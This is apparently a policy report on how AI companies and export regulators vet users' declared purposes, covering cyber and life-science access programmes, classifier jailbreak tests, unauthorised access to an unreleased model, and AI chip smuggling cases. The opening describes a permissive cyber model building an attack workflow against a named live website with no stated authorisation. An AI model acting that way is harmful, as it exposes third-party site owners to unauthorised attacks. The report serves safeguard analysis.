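OpenAI has published an example that shows how much its models' help depends on the user's account. When asked for an exploit of a published flaw, GPT-5.5 wrote it only for a user with trusted access. The next request was to try the exploit on a live website by running a harmless command there. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for a smaller group of users, built a workflow for attacking the named site and tested it on a local practice server. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't meant to be significantly more capable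 than GPT-5.5, and that its training mainly made it more permissive.

The user in this example didn't claim to own the website or give any reason for the test. Linder and colleagues found that changing the opening lines of a request changed whether models complied, but this request had no such lines. OpenAI had already decided to trust the user when it approved the account. This makes it harder for a stranger to talk the model into helping, but an approved user who turns to crime, or a thief using their account, may not need to lie to the model.

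It is only a short demonstration, and OpenAI also monitors use for signs of abuse. We can't infer from this example how often the model would go ahead with an unauthorised target, or how soon anyone would notice.

### From chosen partners to open applications

When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it offered identity checks for individuals and reserved its more permissive models for an invited group. Two months later, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to partners Anthropic chose, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

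In June the company added about 150 more partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing users by the importance of their software avoids relying on what they say about their plans. Anthropic can see for itself that a water utility or an operating system needs protecting, and such organisations have a lot to lose if an employee misuses the model. But this method can't identify honest freelancers who aren't well known.

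Freelancers had to apply for access. In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The first organisations it named ranged from open-source security teams to large enterprises (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a simpler version of its Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level of access and covered the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic invited applications from anyone whose legitimate defensive work was being disrupted by its safeguards.

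An AI company may know little about its users, even on a matter of public record such as nationality. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off access for all users. Access began to return at the end of the month.

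Anthropic merged its two programmes in October. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models, and individuals could apply for a Mythos model for the first time. The companies also tightened account security as they gave more people access. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to get a physical key. From 15 December, Anthropic will require Defense users to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods and will bar them from using long-lived API keys.

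### What the companies have disclosed

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the rate of false declarations in its programme, the number of applicants it has refused, or the number of approved users it later removed for misuse. The public figures are rough and concern admissions. Glasswing had about 200 organisations by June, and OpenAI announced in April that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals. Anthropic has also said that high demand is slowing its Red Team reviews, but not how many applications it has.

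The best-documented failure so far didn't involve a false declaration. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The forum was a Discord channel for people who look for information about unreleased models. The Next Web reported that they had apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. One member's job at a contractor to Anthropic helped them, as did information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, according to Fortune (2026).

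The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and said it had been using the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. That is also a self-declared purpose, and outsiders have little to check it against. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. The news came out two weeks after the access began, and the group could still use the model at that point, according to Fortune.

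The group never filled in an application form, so no form would have stopped them. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners carefully, but a contractor with legitimate access to some of its systems gave the group a way around the gate. Seat limits and managed devices might reduce this kind of diversion. The case suggests that misuse can go unnoticed for some time even when a product is new and closely restricted, though the public reports don't establish when Anthropic first knew.

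In 2026 OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised, called the fault its own error and told those users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. It hasn't said what went wrong or how many people lost access. The fault may have let in people who should have failed the identity check, some of them possibly impostors, or it may equally have affected only honest users whose records were incomplete.

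## What do AI companies ask biologists, and which answers do they check?

Biologists apply through separate programmes. One of them gives approved organisations access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further for drug discovery and other life-science research and released in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treats trusted access, which means vetting who can use the model, as the primary safeguard. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers from its flagship models in real time.

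Blocking of this kind hinders honest biologists. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company retrained a classifier, a program that screens a model's questions and answers, to resist newly discovered ways around it. Afterwards the classifier wrongly flagged 21.5% of items in a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. A researcher whose questions were flagged that often would have good reason to want the filter removed, though Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could reduce the errors.

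### If an impostor gets in

If OpenAI approves an applicant who is lying, Rosalind should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. This safeguard works best against people who ask for such help openly. Wybitul's question about which viral surface features antibodies recognise is ordinary advanced biology, which OpenAI trained Rosalind to answer. An attacker who splits a project into questions like that may never send one that looks malicious.

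After granting access, OpenAI also looks for signs of weapons work and for use that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. It uses automated classifiers, signals from the account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, specialist reviewers. If it finds a problem, it can ask for an explanation, narrow the access or revoke it. But without real-time blocking, the user may already have the answer by the time anyone reviews it.

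Later review is therefore more useful against slow projects. Anthropic's 2025 report assumed that people without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If reviewers had a 10% chance each week of noticing such a user, they would catch about 57% of those who need eight weeks, but only 10% of those who need one. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently say how likely it was that somebody would take a faster route, getting a good plan from the model and carrying it out without further help.

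An impostor would gain more from Rosalind's lower refusal rate than from any extra skill. On questions about what went wrong in unpublished lab procedures, Rosalind scored 53% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 44%. On a virology troubleshooting test, Rosalind scored slightly lower, at 51% against 54%, and OpenAI says it didn't specifically train Rosalind on virology. OpenAI put both models in its "High" category for biological and chemical capability, below "Critical". The gate mostly controls who can use existing capabilities with fewer refusals.

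### What Rosalind applicants must show

Only organisations can get access to Rosalind. On its application page, *Request access*, OpenAI asks for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, sound governance and tight control over who uses the model. Governance includes a way to report misconduct, measures against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety.

| What the applicant must show | How OpenAI describes checking it |
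|---|---|
| Who is submitting the form | Government ID |
| That the organisation is genuine and suitable | Business verification and compliance screening, except for government bodies |
| A legitimate mission and a credible use case | OpenAI's own review |
| Governance and safety oversight | OpenAI's own review |
| Secure, limited access for staff | OpenAI's own review |

The top two rows list the outside checks. Business verification can show that a biotech company exists, and compliance screening probably includes a search of sanctions lists, though OpenAI doesn't specify. Neither can show that the company will run the project it described. A reviewer who knows some biology can judge whether a project is plausible, but a trained biologist can invent a plausible one.

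The person submitting the form certifies that its contents are accurate to the best of their knowledge "after due inquiry and reasonable diligence". This makes it harder to blame a false answer on carelessness.

OpenAI checks the identity of the person who submits the form, who may never use the model. The customer chooses the users and must limit access to people with a legitimate need. OpenAI therefore trusts a pharmaceutical company to know which of its scientists should have access to Rosalind, and to remove that access when a scientist changes jobs.

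Selected government bodies have a separate route to access for approved work such as biodefence and epidemic preparation. OpenAI doesn't describe what replaces the business checks for these bodies.

### OpenAI's route to its mainline models

Organisations that don't need Rosalind can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to use the company's mainline models for biology. Applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. A reviewer can therefore compare the declared purpose with what the organisation does. If a cancer institute wants help with tumour genetics, its website and publications will support the request, while a marketing agency would have to explain why it wants help growing viruses. But a virologist with bad intentions at a virology institute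 would pass easily, because the declared purpose would fit the institute's mission.

The contract requires the customer to tell OpenAI if its answers change. Failing to do so is a material breach, as is giving a false answer. The customer must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms. These duties offer little protection against an organisation that is itself an impostor.

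Customers may use the programme only for the activities in their approved application. The contract's examples range from vaccine development and genomics to supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means studying biology companies before investing in them. If an application covers several of these, OpenAI has little to check later requests against.

OpenAI's help pages also describe the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. Institutions ask their account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons.

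### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's restrictions on biology affect most professionals in the field. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for researchers, but said that its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development questions. Biologists would have to use the less capable Opus models. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the newest filters triggered 85% less often on harmless medical and basic biology questions than Fable 5's original filters. Questions about life-science research and development still went to Opus.

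Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the Life Sciences Verification Program for professionals. Participants use a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research, while all its other safeguards stay in place. The model is powerful. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets, a first step in making many drugs, and two outside laboratories tested the designs. Nearly half worked, compared with 10–15% in typical protein design.

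By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants with the government. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to some US organisations, and the company was working with the government to admit others in the US and elsewhere. Anthropic now offers the latest model to vetted organisations through its verification programmes, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic has published much less about how it vets biologists than about how it vets security workers, and outsiders can't tell which answers anybody verifies. Its usage policy refers to "program-specific eligibility criteria", and its announcements describe who the programme is for but not what an applicant must prove. The announcements also don't explain what the government does. Officials might check applicants against records that a company can't see, or they might only have helped write the rules.

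The 2025 safeguards report gives a little more detail about an earlier system, in which Anthropic exempted some users with a legitimate business need from its real-time classifiers. Staff first checked manually whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. The new programme adjusts the safeguards instead of removing the classifiers altogether, so Anthropic seems to rely less on vetting than it did then, and less than OpenAI does with Rosalind.

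Anthropic had considered that an attacker might abuse an exemption by getting approved as a trusted customer or by stealing a legitimate customer's API key. It thought both unlikely because it vetted users, monitored their use and required them to meet security standards. It also paid outside firms to watch for stolen keys being sold, particularly those of exempted organisations.

There was less evidence for this judgement than for the classifiers. Anthropic had invited the public to attack an earlier set of classifiers trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past them on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, and those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average. The public version of the report describes no similar attempt to get through the vetting with an invented company. Anthropic removed sensitive material from that version, so it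 may have run such a test privately. Without published results, we don't know how long a determined liar would need to pass the vetting.

### Know Your Scientist

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that the places where scientists work should do more of the vetting. It mainly covers specialised tools that design proteins or genomes. The paper argues that nobody can reliably predict from a new sequence whether it would be dangerous, and that the company hosting a tool should therefore decide whether it trusts the user.

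In the first of the plan's three tiers, a researcher applies through their university, company or hospital. The institution confirms who they are and what they do there, and vouches for the proposed use. The host keeps a list of institutions whose confirmation it accepts, and sets stricter requirements for more dangerous tools. It also refuses anyone on government exclusion lists or with a conviction for biological weapons offences. Independent researchers need an institution to sponsor them.

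In the second tier, software compares each sequence the tool generates with those of known pathogens and looks for signs of hazardous functions. If it finds something that the declared purpose doesn't explain, the host can freeze the output until a person has reviewed it. In the third tier, the host monitors each user's behaviour over time for a build-up of smaller discrepancies, and a person again decides whether to suspend the user.

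Feldman and colleagues illustrate the second tier with two researchers who generate similar virus-like sequences. The first has declared that she develops influenza vaccines. The software flags her work, but a reviewer sees that vaccine research explains it, and she carries on. The second has declared that he analyses mitochondrial genomes, the small sets of genes in the parts of a cell that supply its energy. That work gives him no obvious reason to generate viral proteins, so the host investigates further.

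An attacker who understands the system will say that he is developing vaccines. The first tier is supposed to make that harder by requiring an institution to confirm that he does vaccine research. A mitochondrial researcher can't easily claim to work on vaccines if his head of department knows what his lab does. Vouching and monitoring strengthen each other in this way, but only if the institution checks the stated project and doesn't just confirm that it employs him.

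Catching the mismatch also requires a declaration from each researcher or project. OpenAI approves an organisation's use case, and a large university could truthfully describe its work as biomedical research, a description that covers both people in the example. OpenAI would need the university to tell it what each user was working on.

The authors acknowledge that screening against known pathogens misses new designs that don't resemble any of them, which is part of their case for vetting users. If the mitochondrial researcher designed an unfamiliar toxin, the software might flag nothing, and nobody would compare the toxin with his declared purpose. The method also suits tools that produce sequences, and would be little help with a model like Rosalind when the dangerous output is a paragraph of advice about a failed experiment.

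### Institutions, insiders and downloadable models

The proposal assumes that institutions can judge a researcher's qualifications and intentions better than AI companies can. This is surely right for qualifications, since the institution hired the researcher and may have trained them. For intentions, it depends on who at the institution does the judging. A laboratory head might notice a colleague ordering odd supplies or working strange hours, but an administrator handling many access requests may know little more than OpenAI would.

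Institutions also have mixed incentives. A university benefits from access immediately, but suffers for careless vouching only if a researcher misuses the tool and somebody traces the misuse back to the university. Feldman and colleagues would have hosts cut off institutions that repeatedly vouch for bad users, and share lists of those they have excluded so that nobody can switch to a competitor. Cutting off a major university could take tools away from thousands of honest scientists, so a host might well renegotiate instead, as in Kivinen and Kuzmics's model.

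Shared lists would increase the penalty for lying, but they would also make mistakes more harmful. An honest researcher wrongly excluded by one host could lose access everywhere, and the authors leave each host to decide how to handle appeals. They also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That sign may be weak, because a university could turn down an independent scientist just to avoid the paperwork and liability.

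Feldman and colleagues concede that states with enough money could set up front institutions, and see the plan's main strength as deterring lone actors. Insiders are even harder to stop. A researcher with a real post passes the first tier honestly, and if she works on influenza vaccines, her declared purpose will explain most of the suspicious sequences she generates. The third tier might reveal a change in her habits, but Feldman and colleagues accept that slow, careful misuse would be hard to detect.

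None of these checks applies to a model that people can download and run on their own computers, so the authors say developers must not release such tools openly. Some have already been released. One is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across all forms of life, which the authors cite as an example of the genome-design systems that might need especially strict access rules. It is also one of seven open-source models that Anthropic used in September to show how well Mythos 5.1 could speed up biological software. Anyone with suitable hardware can run Evo 2 without stating a purpose or having an institution vouch for them.

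## How often do inspectors find that a declared end use was false?

Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published how often their applicants lie, but US officials have been visiting the buyers of exported goods for years and recording what they find. An exported lathe or rifle has to be somewhere, so an official can go to the address on the paperwork and ask to see it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of dual-use goods for the US Commerce Department, completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. (US fiscal years end on 30 September.)

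### From the buyer's statement to the visit

The buyer tells the exporter who will use the goods and for what, and the exporter has to act on that information. *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020), an audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, sets out the exporter's duties. The exporter works out which controls apply to the product, checks the buyer's name against official lists of barred and suspect parties, and decides whether the sale needs a licence. Officials review licence applications before anything ships. If no licence is needed, the exporter files the details in a government database and sends the goods, perhaps before any official has looked at the declared use.

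An end-use check tests the declaration later, or occasionally while a licence application is pending. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports connected with Russia and Belarus, divides the process into five steps:

1. A specialist searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for deals that look risky. The specialist asks the exporter or shipping company for documents, and generally orders a visit after shipment only if these leave doubts.
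2. The specialist tells the foreign government, the company or both that a visit is coming, and the visiting officer arranges it with the US embassy.
3. The officer goes to the place where the goods should be, checks that the buyer has them and is using them as intended, and collects evidence such as photographs.
4. The officer recommends a rating, the specialist records it, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
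5. If the rating is bad, the specialist adds the company to an internal watch list, and may open an investigative lead or nominate the company for a public list of unverified buyers.

A favourable rating means the buyer is complying with the licence and the export rules. An unfavourable one means the officer found signs of unauthorised use, diversion or some other violation. The rating is "unverified" if the officer couldn't finish the check, for example because the buyer wouldn't cooperate or nobody could find the business or the goods.

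A favourable rating doesn't always confirm the final use. *Export Controls* (2025), a gun-export study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that officials can check any company involved in a deal. A visit to a freight forwarder might show that the company handles goods properly, but not who has them now.

Only 54 of the 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025 took place before shipment. At that stage an officer can find out whether a company exists and has a plausible use for the goods, but can't inspect goods that haven't arrived. The other 97% came after shipment, when the officer could inspect the goods but a false statement would already have got them shipped. End-use checks are therefore closer to the audits Townsend modelled than to a gate.

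### Checks relating to Russia and Belarus

In February 2022 the United States imposed strict controls on dual-use exports to Russia and Belarus. The bureau's policy is to refuse licences for these goods, so anyone buying them for a Russian factory has a strong reason to name a false user in another country. Its specialists therefore looked for shipments at risk of being diverted to Russia or Belarus through other countries. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, officers carried out 676 checks that the bureau's records linked mainly to Russia and Belarus.

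| Rating | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Both years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 143 | 401 | 544 | 80.5% |
| Unfavourable | 2 | 36 | 38 | 5.6% |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 94 | 13.9% |
| Total | 174 | 502 | 676 | 100% |

Unverified cases outnumber unfavourable ones by more than two to one, so any estimate of how often something was wrong depends mostly on what we assume about the unverified cases.

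| Assumption about unverified cases | Calculation | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| None had a problem | 38 of 676 | 5.6% |
| They resemble the completed checks | 38 of 582 | 6.5% |
| Half had a problem | 85 of 676 | 12.6% |
| All had a problem | 132 of 676 | 19.5% |

The second assumption probably gives too low a rate of false declarations. A company that has sent its goods to Russia has good reason to ignore an inspector's messages, so the unverified group probably contains more dishonest buyers than the rest. In one case, the company didn't respond to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The last assumption gives too high a rate, because an honest company may have moved, closed down or been unable to get an inspector into a restricted site. The best estimate for these 676 checks is therefore between 6.5% and 19.5%, and the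 ratings don't allow a narrower range.

The bureau used the top of this range in its reply to the auditors, writing that almost 20% of the checks were "non-favorable", meaning unfavourable or unverified, and that this showed the checks were effective. When the auditors summarised the reply, they changed this to nearly 20% with "unfavorable outcomes". A reader who took that phrase literally would think officers had found violations about three and a half times as often as they did.

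The 38 unfavourable cases can include buyers who described their intended use truthfully, because the rating covers any breach of the export rules, including those on record-keeping and resale. Few of these cases are likely to have led to a legal finding on whether the declaration was false, since such investigations generally take four to five years. Of the 290 cases relating to Russia or Belarus that the bureau opened in the period, only seven had closed when the auditors looked.

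The unfavourable share rose from 1.1% in fiscal 2022 to 7.2% in fiscal 2023. More buyers may have lied after the new controls took effect partway through fiscal 2022. But the number of checks also nearly tripled, and specialists may have become better at picking suspicious buyers to check. Either more lying or better selection could explain the increase.

The auditors also had trouble finding out what some ratings were based on. They examined 157 of the checks in detail, and for 111 of them the bureau's main database lacked supporting documents such as shipping records or evidence from the visit. For seven, specialists couldn't find any documents, not even the officer's report. The 157 included every unfavourable and unverified check but only 25 of the 544 favourable ones, so the audit was least likely to find mistaken favourable ratings, which are the errors that matter most to a gatekeeper.

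### Arms exports and the Blue Lantern programme

Blue Lantern, the State Department's separate programme for weapons and other defence exports, has much higher unfavourable rates. In fiscal 2025 the department closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade-law firm that summarises the department's annual reports. The rate was 36% in fiscal 2024 (123 of 341 cases) and 30% in fiscal 2022. For fiscal 2019, the firm reported that more than 40% of cases involved information that officials couldn't verify or that was inconsistent with the licence application.

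The leading causes show how little of this is proven lying.

| Leading causes of an unfavourable finding | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Negative information about the foreign party, or party unreliable | 27 | 29 |
| Unlicensed party | 22 | Not listed |
| Order or receipt of goods not confirmed | 10 | 20 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |
| Unauthorised re-export or transfer | 4 | Not listed |
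| Existence of foreign party not confirmed | 1 | 9 |

The counts of causes for fiscal 2025 add up to 118, but 27% of 350 is about 95, so some cases probably had more than one cause.

A buyer who refuses to cooperate may be hiding a resale, or may object to foreign officials visiting a defence plant. A buyer without secure storage may still have exactly the weapons it declared, in the place it declared. Jensen, who reviewed the programme's reports for 2009 to 2011, says the negative information can include criminal records or adverse intelligence. Those are good reasons to refuse a sale, but they concern the buyer's character and connections, and an arms dealer with a criminal record may still be telling the truth about a particular order.

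Unauthorised re-export or transfer is the category closest to diversion, and it accounted for four of the 341 cases in fiscal 2024, or 1.2%. That year's checks can therefore support a figure of 36% or 1.2%, depending on what counts as a false declaration. In fiscal 2022, 67 of 226 closed cases were unfavourable, but officials identified only three unauthorised re-exports or transfers and documented no other actual or potential diversion, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. The 1.2% figure probably understates diversion, because buyers can hide it effectively by refusing an inspection. It may also include buyers who declared their purpose honestly and later resold the goods without permission.

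The two departments' headline rates aren't directly comparable either. State lists refusal to cooperate among the causes of an unfavourable finding, while Commerce's auditors treat it as a reason for an unverified rating. The closest match to State's 27% is therefore Commerce's combined figure of 19.5%, not its 5.6%.

Changes from year to year may also come from which cases the State Department picks. It started 292 checks in fiscal 2024 and more than 390 in fiscal 2025, in a different mix of countries. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50%, but the region accounted for only about 2% of the checks started in fiscal 2024. That is roughly six checks, and one unfavourable result in six would give a rate of 16.7%.

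### Forged certificates

An end-user certificate for weapons often carries a government official's signature. An arms dealer can forge the signature, or bribe an official for a real one, and then send the weapons somewhere other than the declared destination.

The two frauds need different checks. Asking the government named on the certificate should expose a forgery, because nobody there will have a record of the order. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the State Department suspended routine visits there and asked the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to verify transactions instead. This might have caught a dealer who had invented a Ukrainian order. It would have been less useful against a corrupt official who had really signed one, and it couldn't show where the weapons went after delivery.

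Some of the 20 unconfirmed orders and deliveries in fiscal 2025 may have involved forged papers, but careless record-keeping could also explain them. The published categories don't separate the two, so they don't show how often papers were forged.

Weapons can also reach the wrong people without any forgery. GAO reported that an American gun used to assassinate an Ecuadorian presidential candidate in 2023 had been exported legally to Peru under a Commerce licence. Government buyers may also break the promises they sign. In February 2025 the US Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents in which foreign partners might have violated the conditions on American arms, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Those conditions cover purpose, transfer and security, so some of the incidents may involve only bad storage.

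### How few shipments get a visit

Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, exporters sent about 9.35 million shipments to China and Hong Kong. The bureau selected 642 of them for a check after shipment, or about one in 14,600, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The number selected each year ranged from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023.

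Of those 642 checks, 23 never happened. The goods involved were worth about $1.75 million, and the bureau had flagged them for reasons such as national security or possible military users. Its managers learned of the missed checks only from the auditors. Another 76 checks stayed open past the bureau's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. A supervisor partly blamed the database, which can't alert anyone to overdue checks, so staff must search the records one at a time.

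The one-in-14,600 figure makes the coverage look worse than it is. When the auditors made a similar comparison for Russia and Belarus, the bureau fairly objected that most American exports fall outside its authority and that many, such as farm products, pose no security risk. The share of sensitive shipments that get a visit would be a more useful figure, and it must be higher. But the bureau had only 11 export control officers abroad, plus one analyst, in the period that the Russia audit covered. A buyer who doesn't stand out in the records has little reason to expect a visit.

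Companies that did not pass a check may not have faced prompt consequences either. In the Russia and Belarus checks, specialists opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable cases, although their guidance required one. For the 94 unverified cases, they left 15 companies off the watch list and added 19 more only after the auditors asked. One company was added 706 days after its check closed, and until then it could have appeared on new licence applications without triggering the list's extra screening.

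### Why these rates aren't the rate of lying

Officials visit buyers when something looks wrong. The State Department stresses that Blue Lantern checks target the transactions most at risk rather than a random sample, as Jensen noted. Commerce's specialists also drop many cases when the paperwork resolves their doubts, so the buyers who do get a visit look even more suspicious.

Inspecting only risky buyers can greatly overstate how often end-use statements are false, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose exporters receive 10,000 statements, of which 500 look risky. If 20% of the risky statements and 1% of the others are false, there are 100 false statements among the risky ones and 95 among the rest, so the true rate is just under 2%. An agency that visits only the risky buyers, and always discovers the truth, will report a rate of 20% and miss nearly half of the false statements.

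But officials don't always go where the risk is greatest. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a lack of money had limited checks in countries where companies were known to be passing semiconductors on to Russia. Of the 36 countries that the government considered at high risk for diversion or misuse of guns in 2024, 26 were not covered by any of the bureau's export control officers. Gaps like these would tend to lower the observed rate.

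Specialists also choose cases in different ways. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of those the auditors interviewed didn't know about or use the main guide for choosing high-priority cases, and none carried out a formal risk assessment. They also didn't record the analysis behind their choices, so there is no good way to estimate the rate of false declarations among all buyers from the buyers visited. Such records might have let a statistician estimate how likely each shipment was to get a visit and correct the overall rate for it.

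Visits also miss some false declarations. The company often knows the officer is coming and can clear away evidence, or bring goods back for the day. It can also wait until the officer leaves before diverting the goods. A pallet of AI chips could be on a truck that evening, though a machine tool would be harder to move. And an officer who sees a machine making tractor parts can't tell what it was making the day before.

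The inspector may also have a conflict of interest. When the bureau has no staff of its own available, it sometimes asks commercial officers at US embassies, whose main job is promoting American exports. GAO found 14 such checks on guns and related items in fiscal 2021 to 2023. In 11 of them, the officer was also responsible for recruiting foreign businesses to attend an American gun trade show. In two cases, the officer signed up the buyer for the show while still completing the check. That doesn't prove any of the ratings were wrong, but an unfavourable rating would have lost the officer a potential attendee.

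### What a random sample would add

The bureau could learn much more by choosing some of its visits at random from all shipments of sensitive goods. If it had set aside a tenth of its fiscal 2025 checks for this, it would have made 184 random visits. If 2% of the statements were false and inspections were always right, officers would expect to find about four false statements. Four in 184 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 5.5%. Five years of this would give 920 visits and about 18 false statements, narrowing the range to roughly 1.2% to 3.1%.

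A random sample would also show how good the specialists are at spotting false statements. The bureau presents its rate of nearly 20% as evidence that the checks work, but nobody knows what rate officers would have found by choosing buyers at random. If random visits turned up problems 2% of the time, the specialists' choices would be about ten times better than chance, but if the figure were 15%, the specialists would be adding little and false statements would be far more common than anyone had assumed.

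The drawback of random visits is that officers would spend time on buyers who are almost certainly honest. At the rates in the invented example, 184 visits to risky buyers would find about 37 false statements, and the same number of random visits would find about 33 fewer each year. The bureau has already resisted a milder proposal from the auditors, that it assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. It replied that an arbitrary number would pressure officers to rush their inspections.

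Unverified cases would remain a problem even in a random sample. If officers proved 2% of statements false but couldn't complete 14% of the visits, the true rate of false statements could be anywhere from 2% to 16%. Visiting more buyers wouldn't narrow that range. The bureau would do better to investigate a small random sample of the unverified cases much more thoroughly, with repeat visits and a search for the goods, to estimate how many of those buyers had lied.

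It would also have to learn how often its officers are fooled. Undercover investigators can measure this directly for other gates because they know their own story is false. For exports, officers could revisit a random sample of buyers with favourable ratings some months later, with as little notice as possible, to check whether the goods are still there. Surprise visits may be impossible in countries where officers have to arrange them through the host government.

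## How have AI chips been bought under false end-use declarations?

Court cases show what a buyer declared and what happened to the goods in more detail than inspection ratings do. The United States began restricting exports of its most capable AI chips to China in October 2022, and exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to send them there. Sales to customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand didn't need one, according to a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement (Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*). Whether the government reviewed a sale could therefore depend on who the buyer said the end user was.

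### A buyer in Texas and a customer in Thailand

In January 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of the Texas company Hao Global, ordered $55.6 million of Nvidia hardware from Lenovo, according to The Wire China. The order covered 300 circuit boards carrying 2,400 AI chips. Hsu falsely told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. A company called Fortune Global had wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. He tried to export chips from the order in February, but it never got through.

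Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the US Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

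Agents found part of the wider network at a warehouse in New Jersey. On 10 May 2025, according to Fox, they received information that pallets of Nvidia chips there were bound for China. Two days later they saw people replacing Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", apparently a fake company. The bureau detained the chips. The intended recipient thought an undercover agent had stolen them, and an alleged conspirator offered $1 million for their release. He wanted the chips inspected before he paid, and six people came to do it.

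Benlin Yuan, president of an IT company in Virginia, allegedly helped organise those inspectors and prepare a false story for the authorities about the final customer. Prosecutors charged him in November 2025. Hsu's guilty plea doesn't establish anything about Yuan.

Hsu's declaration to Lenovo was false from the start. Lenovo might have caught it before delivery by contacting the Thai company or asking where the deposit came from. It would have learned less by checking who owned Hao Global, because the owner was Hsu.

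### Dummy servers at Super Micro

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people in what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The case involves servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

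The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for the company's own use. The defendants and those executives then allegedly prepared false records to convince Super Micro that the company was the end user, and a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

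Super Micro's compliance team audited the servers in August 2025, but according to prosecutors, the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of servers already in China. They later put some of the same dummies in a warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

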